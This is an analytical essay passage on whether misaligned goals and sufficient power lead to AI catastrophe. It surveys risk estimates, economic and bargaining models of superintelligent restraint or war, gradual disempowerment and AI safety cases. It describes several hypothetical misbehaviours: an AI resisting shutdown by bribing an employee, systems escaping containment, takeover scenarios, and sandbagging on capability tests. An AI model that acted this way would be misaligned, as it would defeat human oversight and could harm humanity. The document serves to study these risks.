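Rewarding cooperation looks more attractive. Shulman suggested that, if reliably safe systems proved infeasible, developers might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands are cheap to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system gets from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression. In a later essay in his series, Carlsmith examines the difficulties of doing this:

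- Rewards make little difference to a system that can easily take everything anyway.
- Developers may not know what the system wants. They could offer something useful for almost any goal, such as computing power, or promise to find out later and pay then.
- The reward must improve the permitted option more than the rogue one. Computing power handed over in advance might help the system escape, so payment should depend on cooperation that people can verify.
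- The system has to believe the promise, which is harder to arrange for rewards in the distant future.
- The reward must be large enough to change the system's choice and small enough to be worth paying.

The last difficulty is severe for a system that always wants more. To raise the linear system's threshold from 0.1 percent to 50 percent by reward alone, people would have to give it half of everything it could seize. A system that wanted only a modest amount of computing time might be satisfied with very little. Whether option control succeeds can therefore depend on how well motivation control has already worked.

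Carlsmith considers option control most promising for systems that are not superintelligent. Their strategies are more limited, so people are more likely to anticipate or detect them, and these systems might also help make their successors safer. A superintelligent system could use strategies that no human would think of or recognise in time. Making rogue action harder could still affect its incentives, even if it had some ways left to go rogue. But he thinks that by the time developers build superintelligent systems, they will probably need a mature science of motivation control as well.

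## Whether misalignment and power together are sufficient

According to premise 4, a goal-directed system with misaligned goals and enough power will cause a catastrophe. But enough power means only that the system could overcome people's resistance. It might still leave them alone, trade with them or take only part of what they own. Premise 4 is true only if something rules these outcomes out.

### Carlsmith's estimates

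Carlsmith (2021) assigns a probability to each step between building powerful AI systems and catastrophe. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability below is conditional on the premises above it.

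| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 14% |
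| This will scale up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith is not confident in these numbers. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, for example because someone builds such a system out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says he is substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the median view at Anthropic, the AI company he was about to join.

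Half of Carlsmith's premises concern whether people will be able and motivated to build dangerous systems, and how hard it will be to avoid building them. If all of those are true, the other three give 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. This isn't an estimate of the probability of premise 4, because Carlsmith's systems are highly capable but may not be able to defeat everyone who resists them. A trillion dollars is roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he thinks the step from there to the disempowerment of humanity is very large.

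His doubts about that step mostly concern power. He expects weaker systems to give early warnings, for example by lying or breaking out of contained environments. People might respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as they have held back from cloning humans. But he thinks relying on this would be too optimistic. For example, climate change is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

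Most of these doubts disappear if we assume that a system can overcome all resistance. The remaining doubts are about whether the system would use its power and whether the result would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith is fairly confident that it would be. He doubts that intelligence alone would give systems good objectives, since a program designed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He allows that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, provided people choose to do so.

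### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Here "destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in the population, and people's loss of the ability to make meaningful choices about their future. Humanity might survive in four main ways, each of which makes one of the premises false.

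| Survival story | What happens | Premise it makes false |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful. | Systems will become extremely powerful. |
| Cultural plateau | People ban research that would make them extremely powerful. | Systems will become extremely powerful. |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity. | Powerful systems will destroy humanity. |
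| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity. | Powerful systems will destroy humanity. |

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each had a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the risk would be about 6 percent.

Only the alignment story bears on premise 4, because in the other stories either the system never has enough power or people can disable it. The standard for "alignment" is also lower in that story than elsewhere in this account. Thorstad's system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, but it still fits the alignment story if it has no wish to destroy humanity.

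Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that this story will come true. They expect companies to build AI workers that pursue long-term goals for the benefit of some people over others, which would bring the systems into conflict with people. They also appeal to instrumental convergence. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that neither point shows that the conflict would end in destruction. Nation states also make long-term plans, favour their own citizens and come into conflict with foreigners, but we would want to know how and why a sufficiently powerful state would destroy humanity before concluding that it would.

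Svarc's objection to instrumental convergence is similar to Thorstad's. He thinks the pessimists must defend a much stronger claim than instrumental convergence, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, a system's best chance of achieving everything it cares about is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. He also finds their evidence about training weak. One of their examples is a model that learned to ask an unnecessary question before working out a sum, which is very different from wanting to destroy anyone.

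Svarc is right that a step is missing, but the comparison with nation states is less reassuring than he suggests. People run states, and states need people to work, pay taxes and fight. An AI system might not need people for anything. Powerful states have also often ended the self-government of weaker peoples without wishing to wipe them out. If an AI system permanently ended self-government for everyone, it would have destroyed humanity in the broad sense that *AI Survival Stories* uses.

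### Reasons for a superintelligence to hold back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on the system having good values. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc that people own. Thompson asks when the system would do better by limiting what it takes, and he weakens people's position step by step.

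In his starting case, people can punish theft, for example by cutting off the system's electricity. If the threat is credible, the system buys the zinc instead of stealing it. People will carry out the threat only if punishing the theft is less bad for them than putting up with it. This case doesn't count against premise 4, because a system that people can punish effectively doesn't have enough power.

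Thompson then assumes that the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move their zinc production to a rival's territory if the local system takes too much. If the system takes everything, it gets S in that period and s in each later period, after people have moved production away. If it takes only a moderate share, people stay and it gets T in every period, where S > T > s. As in Saklakov's model, the system discounts later income by a factor δ per period, and a more patient system has a higher δ.

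A payment of T in every period is worth T/(1 − δ) in total. Taking everything is worth S now, plus s in every later period. Restraint is therefore at least as good when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 1, the system should hold back if δ is at least 4/9 (about 0.44). At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 60 and taking everything is worth 19. At δ = 0.2, restraint is worth 7.5 and taking everything is worth 10.25, so an impatient system would rob people even though it would lose most of its later income.

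The same formula applies when there is a single dominant system and nowhere to flee. Here s is low because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce more. A patient system would tax people instead of robbing them, as a dictator who expects to rule for decades might. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient because it has no natural lifespan. It might limit its own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax rate, if this encouraged people to produce more. He argues similarly that a patient system that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if doing so raised output.

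In Thompson's bleakest case, the system has only one opportunity to take from people and no stake in their future. People can respond by producing only enough to live on. That leaves little to steal, so the system has to pay in advance if it wants more. Let E be the value of the zinc it would receive one period after paying, and I the value of ignoring people and doing something else. The system pays in advance if its discount factor, δ, is at least I/E. For example, if E is 5 and I is 3, δ must be at least 0.6.

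This threat is harder to carry out than the model implies. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, but billions of people would have to keep their output low, and each of them would be better off producing a little more. They also can't withhold what already exists, such as land, mines, power stations and computers, so a system that wanted those would not have to wait for future production.

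Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: people can't impose credible punishments, they have nowhere to go, and the system is short-sighted. (He therefore warns that deliberately making AI systems short-sighted could backfire.)

### Whether the system needs people

Thompson's conclusion depends on people remaining useful, which he defends with the principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because it gives her more time for surgery. Similarly, a superintelligence might be better than people at producing zinc but leave that work to them so it can use its computing power to design spacecraft.

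This shows why a system might want people's labour, but it doesn't show that their labour would be worth more than the resources they live on. A worker might produce zinc worth $1 a day to the system, while the land and energy that keep the worker alive would let the system's own machines produce $5 worth. Buying the worker's zinc might be better for the system than going without it, but taking over those resources would be better still. The surgeon doesn't face this choice because she couldn't lawfully take her secretary's house.

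*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* similarly argues that people are not the best possible tools for most purposes and might be a threat to the system. On this view, most goals that place no value on human welfare in itself would give the system reason to kill everyone if there were a sufficiently easy and reliable way to do it.

Thompson's formula can represent the disagreement. If the system can itself use people's land and energy, its income doesn't collapse after it takes everything, so s is higher. In the table, S stays at 10 and T at 6.

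| Later income after taking everything (s) | Minimum δ for restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 6 or more | No δ below 1 is high enough |

Once s reaches T, the system's patience no longer protects people. If the system could earn 8 per period without people, a patient system would gain more from replacing them than an impatient one would, because it would care more about the extra income in later periods.

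People would probably be useful to the first powerful systems, since AI currently relies on infrastructure that people maintain. But a patient system might tax people while it needed them and use the proceeds to build machines to replace them. Thompson's argument is therefore most convincing for a system that depends on human work and has no prospect of ending that dependence.

Thompson argues that a self-sufficient system would have little reason to steal from people, and that people might pay it to limit pollution and other side effects. This argument is weak because a system that doesn't need human workers could still have a use for the land people occupy, and it is unclear what people could offer a system that needs nothing they produce.

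### Permanent taxation

Even if Thompson is right that a dominant system would tax people, that would still be a catastrophe by the definition used here. He writes that people in this case "have no choices". They can't leave, punish the system or vote it out, and the arrangement lasts for as long as it suits the system. They might be healthy and even prosperous, but they would have permanently lost the ability to decide what happens to them.

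Thompson uses "catastrophe" to mean something closer to total confiscation, so he can say without contradiction that a patient monopolist avoids it. His model is a good reason to doubt that misalignment and power are sufficient for extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they are sufficient for disempowerment, because a patient monopolist still rules people permanently.

His case with rival systems is harder to classify. People who can move between rulers have some influence over how the rulers treat them, and competition might leave them quite free. But they couldn't remove the rulers, and they would lose this influence if the rivals agreed not to compete for them.

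### Bargaining and war

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. It starts from a standard political science model of war, in which two sides want the same resources and fighting destroys some of them. In this model, there is always some division that both sides would prefer to war.

Let the resources be worth 1, let p be the AI side's chance of winning a war, and let d be the share of the resources that the war would destroy. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so any agreement that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both.

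Goldstein nevertheless thinks war between AI systems and people would be relatively likely, because the conditions that usually make such agreements possible might be missing. First, the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI side thinks it has an 80 percent chance, it will demand at least 0.64. If people think they have a 70 percent chance, they will demand at least 0.56. These demands add up to at least 1.2, more than there is to share. Such disagreement is likely because a benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of military victory, there have been no earlier wars between AI systems and people to learn from, and many people may assume that AI will always be a docile tool.

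Agreement can also fail when both sides know the odds, if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose people and an AI side are dividing resources worth 1 in each of two rounds. The winner of a war in the first round takes the resources in both rounds, but war destroys a fifth of them. The AI side has a 20 percent chance of winning now and will have a 95 percent chance in the second round. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 per round, or 1.28 in total. If they make peace, the AI side could give them everything in the first round. But in the second it could expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 by fighting, so it would leave them at most 0.24. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.24 to people, so they do better by attacking immediately. The AI side would like to promise them more in the second round, but they have no reason to believe it would keep the promise.

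Goldstein notes that Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a shift in power of this kind. He expects the problem to be unusually severe with AI, because its capabilities may improve quickly and in sudden jumps. Some of the things the two sides would most want to bargain over would also change their relative power. For example, an AI system would become weaker if it agreed to have an off switch and stronger if people agreed to let it improve itself.

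A war with AI systems might also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes observe unspoken limits, such as staying on their own side of a sea or not using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to recognise the same boundary. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would share fewer boundaries, and a limited conflict could more easily become a total one.

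Salib and Goldstein reach a related conclusion in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). In their basic model, humanity and one moderately powerful AI system each choose once whether to attack the other or ignore it. By default they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides could gain more from trade than from conflict. This might work while courts can enforce the rules against both sides. A court can't enforce a contract against a system that can overpower the state, so the proposal has the same limit as Thompson's punishments.

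The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* suggests that machine intelligence may change how well parties can make credible commitments. If a system could prove it would keep a promise, the problem of shifting power would be much smaller. The agenda also warns that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable.

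These models show how a misaligned system could end up at war even when it would prefer an agreement, but they are less informative about a system with an overwhelming advantage. Goldstein excludes systems that are dramatically stronger than people, because people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. With p = 0.99 and d = 0.01, war is worth about 0.98 to the AI side, so the best agreement people could hope for would leave them with 2 percent, which might save their lives but would be close to a surrender.

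### What would make the conditions sufficient

As it stands, premise 4 is false, because a system can have misaligned goals and enough power without causing a catastrophe. For example, the green tea system could be strong enough to rule the world but have no interest in doing so. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards to capability, but they say that even this longer list isn't sufficient. They also argue that an extreme disaster isn't necessarily existential, and that calling it existential requires explaining why people would fail to recover.

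To make catastrophe certain, the following would also have to be true:

1. Given everything the system values, taking control or doing great damage is better for it than any peaceful course that is actually available. An agreement that it would prefer counts only if the two sides can reach it and trust each other to keep it.
2. The system recognises this option and acts on it.
3. The attempt succeeds. If "enough power" means only a good chance of winning, the system could still lose.
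4. The result is death or destruction on a global scale, or a loss of human control that people can never reverse.

Adding these conditions makes the argument valid but less informative. They describe a system that has a reason to cause a catastrophe, tries to do so and succeeds, so the premises already include the catastrophe. The important question is how often a misaligned and powerful system would meet these conditions.

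Misalignment and power come very close to being sufficient for disempowerment when a system values resources without limit, gives little weight to people and is nearly certain to win. Such a system has a strong reason to take control, and it would probably notice this if it plans well. It also has a reason to keep control permanently, because people might otherwise take the resources back. Extinction requires something more, such as the system having a better use for people's resources than keeping them alive. If a system has modest goals, or cares enough about people governing themselves, misalignment and power may be far from sufficient, however powerful it is.

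## Whether catastrophe needs both conditions

According to premises 2 and 3, a system can cause a catastrophe by pursuing its goals only if it has both misaligned goals and enough power. But AI could contribute to a catastrophe even when every system has the goals its owner wants, or when nobody resists. Whether such cases refute the premises or fall outside their scope depends on how broadly we define "misaligned" and "power".

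### Who intends the harm

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort possible cases of omnicide (the killing of all or almost all humans) by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. They give one scenario for each category.

| Who intends to kill | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and take over most work, consumption and political power. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops, and most people starve. |
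| States | Rival countries give their drone fleets automatic rules for striking back. One violation sets off a chain of attacks that grows into a global war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a lethal pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. |
| Individuals | Terrorists and their AI systems rehearse a global attack in a simulated world until they have removed its weak points. |
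| An AI system | A social media system acts to prevent its own shutdown. It bribes an employee to steal a more general system, and the two take over the internet. They eventually use people as raw material. |

If a scenario fits several categories, it belongs to the first one that applies. Critch and Tsimerman count a killing as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some of the victims, so the drone war falls in the category for states.

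Only the last scenario is clearly the kind of catastrophe that the two-condition argument describes. But the scenarios are illustrations, so the four-to-one split between categories doesn't show which kind is more likely. The categories also don't correspond exactly to whether a system is misaligned. A misaligned system that made the planet uninhabitable as a by-product of its industry would belong in the first row, because it wouldn't be trying to kill anyone.

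### A faithful system with a malicious user

The AI systems in the terrorist scenario do what their users ask, but they still count as misaligned here because the people affected don't want the outcome. Premise 2 therefore holds, although training a system to follow instructions more faithfully would not make it less misaligned when a terrorist uses it. Premise 1 also excludes some useful tools that have no goals, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which could help someone design a pathogen.

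Terrorists using an AI system still need enough capability to cause a catastrophe, but they may have it only in combination with the system. For example, the system might know how to make a pathogen and the group might have the laboratory, with neither having both. Testing only what the system could do by itself would miss this danger.

Rehearsing an attack in simulation could also greatly raise its chance of success. If an attack has 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the whole plan has a 12 percent chance. Raising each step to 99 percent would raise the total to 82 percent. But a simulation reveals only the weak points it reproduces, and it is hard to simulate how police forces and frightened crowds would react.

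### A well-meaning system that makes a mistake

Suppose a government relies on an AI system to detect missile attacks. The system's only goal is to report accurately, which is what everyone wants. It mistakes sunlight on clouds for a launch, and the country's leaders believe the report and fire their own missiles. The system had a good goal, and it didn't have to overcome any resistance because the leaders trusted it.

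It is clearer to say that the goal was good and the belief was false than to say that the goal was misaligned. Someone could defend premise 2 by arguing that the goal was misaligned because pursuing it led to an outcome nobody wanted. But by that standard, a surgeon who removes the wrong kidney because of a mislabelled scan has bad goals.

### Systematic and random error

A system may also fail without aiming consistently at anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by being a "hot mess" whose errors serve no goal. They put the same question to a model many times and split its error into two parts:

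Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the researchers' term for the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the errors are completely consistent, to 1, when all of the error comes from variance.

For example, suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 milligrams, and three systems recommend doses as follows. (For multiple-choice questions, the researchers use a version of the formula designed for probabilities.)

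| Recommended dose | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 10 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 or 18, equally often | 14 | 16 | 16 | 0.5 |

The system that always recommends 14 behaves as if it had the wrong target. The one that alternates between 6 and 14 is right on average but recommends the wrong dose for every patient.

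Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, which were among the leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

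Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or more inconsistent.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

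Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI system pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Critics have questioned both the wording and the evidence. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a blog post by RobertM, objects that this technical sense of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, since a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as coherent. In replies to the post, the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications, but they defended their main finding. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this finding might reflect the questions rather than the models, because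 a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can.

Even if the finding extends to much more capable systems, it affects some routes to catastrophe more than others. Rogue action requires coherence, among other things, because defeating people who resist takes many steps towards the same outcome. If a takeover needed ten correct choices in a row and an erratic system made each one correctly half the time, the takeover would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. But a single random error at a power plant or a missile warning centre might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

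The finding is also less reassuring when developers specify goals badly. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives in their own tasks were well specified. They worry that bias would come to dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue the flawed objective more accurately.

### Loyal systems in conflict

Several systems can cause harm together even if each serves its owner. Critch and Tsimerman describe a drone war in which governments show toughness by programming their fleets to respond automatically to any violation. If each fleet answers an attack with one 50 percent larger, a strike on one target grows into a strike on about 58 targets after ten replies.

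Both governments would regret these rules, so we could say that the fleets are misaligned with what their owners really want. But nobody could find the fault by examining one fleet alone. The same rule would let the fighting die down if the opponent answered each attack with an attack half as large, because the attacks would shrink by a quarter with every exchange. Neither fleet has to be able to defeat humanity to cause the catastrophe, either. They only have to keep fighting each other while the leaders who want to stop the fighting find it difficult in practice and worry about looking weak.

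### Control that people give away

Premise 3 assumes that people would resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI system sought power and capabilities never jumped suddenly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but even more because these institutions can't function without them. Companies need workers, whose wages also make them customers. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who might refuse an order. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, including policing and fighting, every government could be in that position.

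Competition might lead people to let this happen. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people become dependent on a government that no longer needs their labor or taxes.

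The early stages might look like success. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them, roughly labour's share in the United States. AI then raises output to 1,000 and workers' earnings to 90. Workers are 50 percent richer, but their share has fallen to 9 percent, and with it their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute disempowerment if people struggle to meet their basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. If the price of necessities tripled, the workers' 90 units would buy only half as much of them as 60 once did.

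*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If these teams work more efficiently but their output reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even though people are still involved.

Dependence alone isn't permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki say that people must also have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. But people may not notice that they are nearing that point. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded authority. It adds that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

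Estimates of the risk are personal guesses. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 guess by Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise in response, and that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

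Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace people who hold out, and they think AI-equipped security forces could make protest ineffective. But security forces that suppress protests are overcoming resistance, so the gradual route avoids premise 3 only as long as people go along with it. After that, somebody needs enough power to defeat them, although it could be a government using obedient AI systems rather than a rogue system.

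### Accumulated damage and a fragile world

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment as one kind of risk, with many agents and no single defining event. But the two can end differently, because gradual disempowerment might leave a prosperous society that never collapses.

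Kasirzadeh's main scenario is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. None of these problems is an existential threat by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

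A simple power grid shows how fragility changes the size of the shock needed to cause a collapse. Suppose ten power stations share the demand equally, and each can supply up to 100 megawatts. When one fails, the others have to supply its share, and any station that exceeds its limit shuts down.

| Total demand | Load per station after one failure | Failures needed to bring down the grid |
|---|---|---|
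| 800 megawatts | 89 megawatts | 3 |
| 950 megawatts | 106 megawatts | 1 |

An attacker who can disable only one station can't harm the first grid but can black out the second. Likewise, a system with modest capability could start a catastrophe in a sufficiently fragile world. Under the global vulnerability conditions, at least one system has a real chance of disempowering humanity. No system needs that ability in a fragile world, where even an equipment fault might be the trigger.

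Kasirzadeh's case is weakest on whether the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a crisis could reach every country, but not why people could never rebuild. Her scenario also relies on an orchestrated attack, so it still involves hostile intentions.

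### Stretching the two terms

A defender of the two-condition argument could try to make all these cases fit by defining its terms broadly. Kulveit and colleagues already use "alignment" for how well any system, from software to an economy, satisfies what people want. In this sense, an economy that starved people to run computers would be misaligned even if every machine in it were obedient. "Power" could likewise include power that people had given away.

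| Case | What would count as misaligned | What would count as power |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | The user and the system together | What they can do together |
| False missile warning | The arrangement of system, leaders and weapons | The leaders' trust in the system |
| Drone war | The combination of the two fleets' rules | The fleets' combined weapons |
| Gradual disempowerment | The economy and the state | The control that people gave up |
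| Collapse of a fragile world | Society as a whole | Any shock big enough to start the collapse |

Every case now fits the claim, but so would almost any disaster. The claim is now that a catastrophe happens only if something leads to an outcome people don't want and nothing stops it. That is close to a definition of catastrophe, so no discovery about AI could count against it.

The stretched claim is also less useful. On the narrow reading, a developer could block the route to catastrophe by ensuring that one system's goals were aligned or by showing that it couldn't overcome resistance. On the wide reading, the developer would also have to deal with the system's users, its rivals and the economy. Kulveit and colleagues have a good reason to call an economy misaligned, because the idea helps them ask how institutions could keep serving people who no longer do the work. But the term shouldn't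 be stretched just to protect a claim from counterexamples.

### The claim that survives

Not every catastrophe involving AI requires both misaligned goals and sufficient capability. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that both are necessary for a goal-directed system to cause a catastrophe despite people trying to stop it.

The capability condition is nearly true by definition, since a system that defeats its opponents must have been able to. It is still useful because people can study a system's abilities and their own defences before any conflict begins.

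A system's mistake may seem purely factual even when its goals are also misaligned. Suppose the missile warning system can also launch missiles, and officers who have noticed its error try to switch it off. People want to be able to stop a system that may be wrong. If this one locks the officers out because it has wrongly concluded that the country is under attack, it gives that wish too little weight, so its goals are misaligned too. Concern for people's welfare may not prevent this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a correctly specified welfare objective may penalize capturing human oversight only slightly.

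The restriction matters when someone uses the argument to estimate risk. Suppose the argument shows that the risk from misaligned, powerful systems is at most 2 percent, but misuse, accidents and gradual loss of control add another 3 percent. The total risk could then be as high as 5 percent, and most of it might remain even if someone proved that no AI system could defeat humanity by itself.

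## What limits on capability guarantee

If premise 3 is true, showing that a system is too weak to do serious harm is enough to rule out a catastrophe caused by the system pursuing its own goals. But the evidence of weakness may be misleading, and even a correct finding can go out of date.

### The inability argument as a safety case

In industries such as nuclear energy, aviation and railways, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety Cases* (2024) applies them to AI and compares four kinds of argument to four reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant who can't walk yet (inability), a prisoner in jail (control), or someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security service might vouch that the diamond is secure (deference).

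An inability argument has to hold even if nobody restricts the system. Arguments that rely on limiting its tools or network access are control arguments.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It has five main steps:

1. The developers list ways the system could lead to harm. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a novice who uses the system to find and exploit security holes in a country's critical infrastructure.
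2. They choose safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. For hacking, these might be "capture the flag" exercises, in which the system has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice computer.
3. They set a pass mark, ideally by measuring how well people with different levels of skill do on the same tasks.
4. They test the system as thoroughly as the scenario requires, which may mean giving it extra tools and training it on worked solutions.
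5. If it stays below the pass mark, they conclude that it could not raise the novice to the level of a more skilled attacker.

This template covers people misusing a system, but developers can use the same steps for a system that might act by itself. *Safety Cases* considers the danger of a system that supports itself on the internet, copying itself and accumulating money. As a safe stand-in for this, testers could check whether the system can open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

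Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test at least the "easiest" scenarios, which require the least skill, because a system that can't help with a basic attack probably can't help with a sophisticated one. This is reasonable when skills build on one another, but an AI system's abilities may be uneven. A system that failed at basic hacking might still be very good at persuading an employee to reveal a password.

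### Where the argument can fail

The conclusion depends on four assumptions: the testers considered every serious route to harm, their tests drew out the system's full ability, the result still holds when people add new tools or run many copies, and the world's defences have not weakened.

The first assumption is hard to establish because nobody can design a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose testing a system's ability to carry out familiar attacks, but for novel ones they rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. This part of the case depends on how quickly people would respond rather than on what the system is unable to do. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might arrive faster than the response, and that developers have strong incentives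 not to withdraw a product.

*Safety Cases* adds that the testers must be about as good as the system and its users at finding dangerous strategies. If the system is much better at this, the testers' list of strategies is likely to be incomplete. The paper recommends that independent experts write a "risk case" against each system, so that approval works more like a trial. This would help with strategies people can think of, but it wouldn't rule out others.

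The second assumption can fail because a system may be able to do more than it did in a test. The testers may not have found the right instructions or tools, or the system may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The main remedy is to train the system further (fine-tuning) on human solutions to the test tasks. If it still fails the tasks, it probably lacks the ability.

Fine-tuning can miss an ability too. The training examples might use a method that doesn't suit the system, even though it can already do the task another way. A government with better training data might bring out an ability that the testers missed. A sufficiently advanced system might also resist the training. *Safety Cases* describes the assumptions behind this use of fine-tuning as not well understood.

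Sandbagging is a particular problem for the inability argument, which is supposed to hold whatever the system's goals are. A system with misaligned goals may have a reason to fail the test deliberately, so a developer who can't verify its goals has less reason to trust a failing result.

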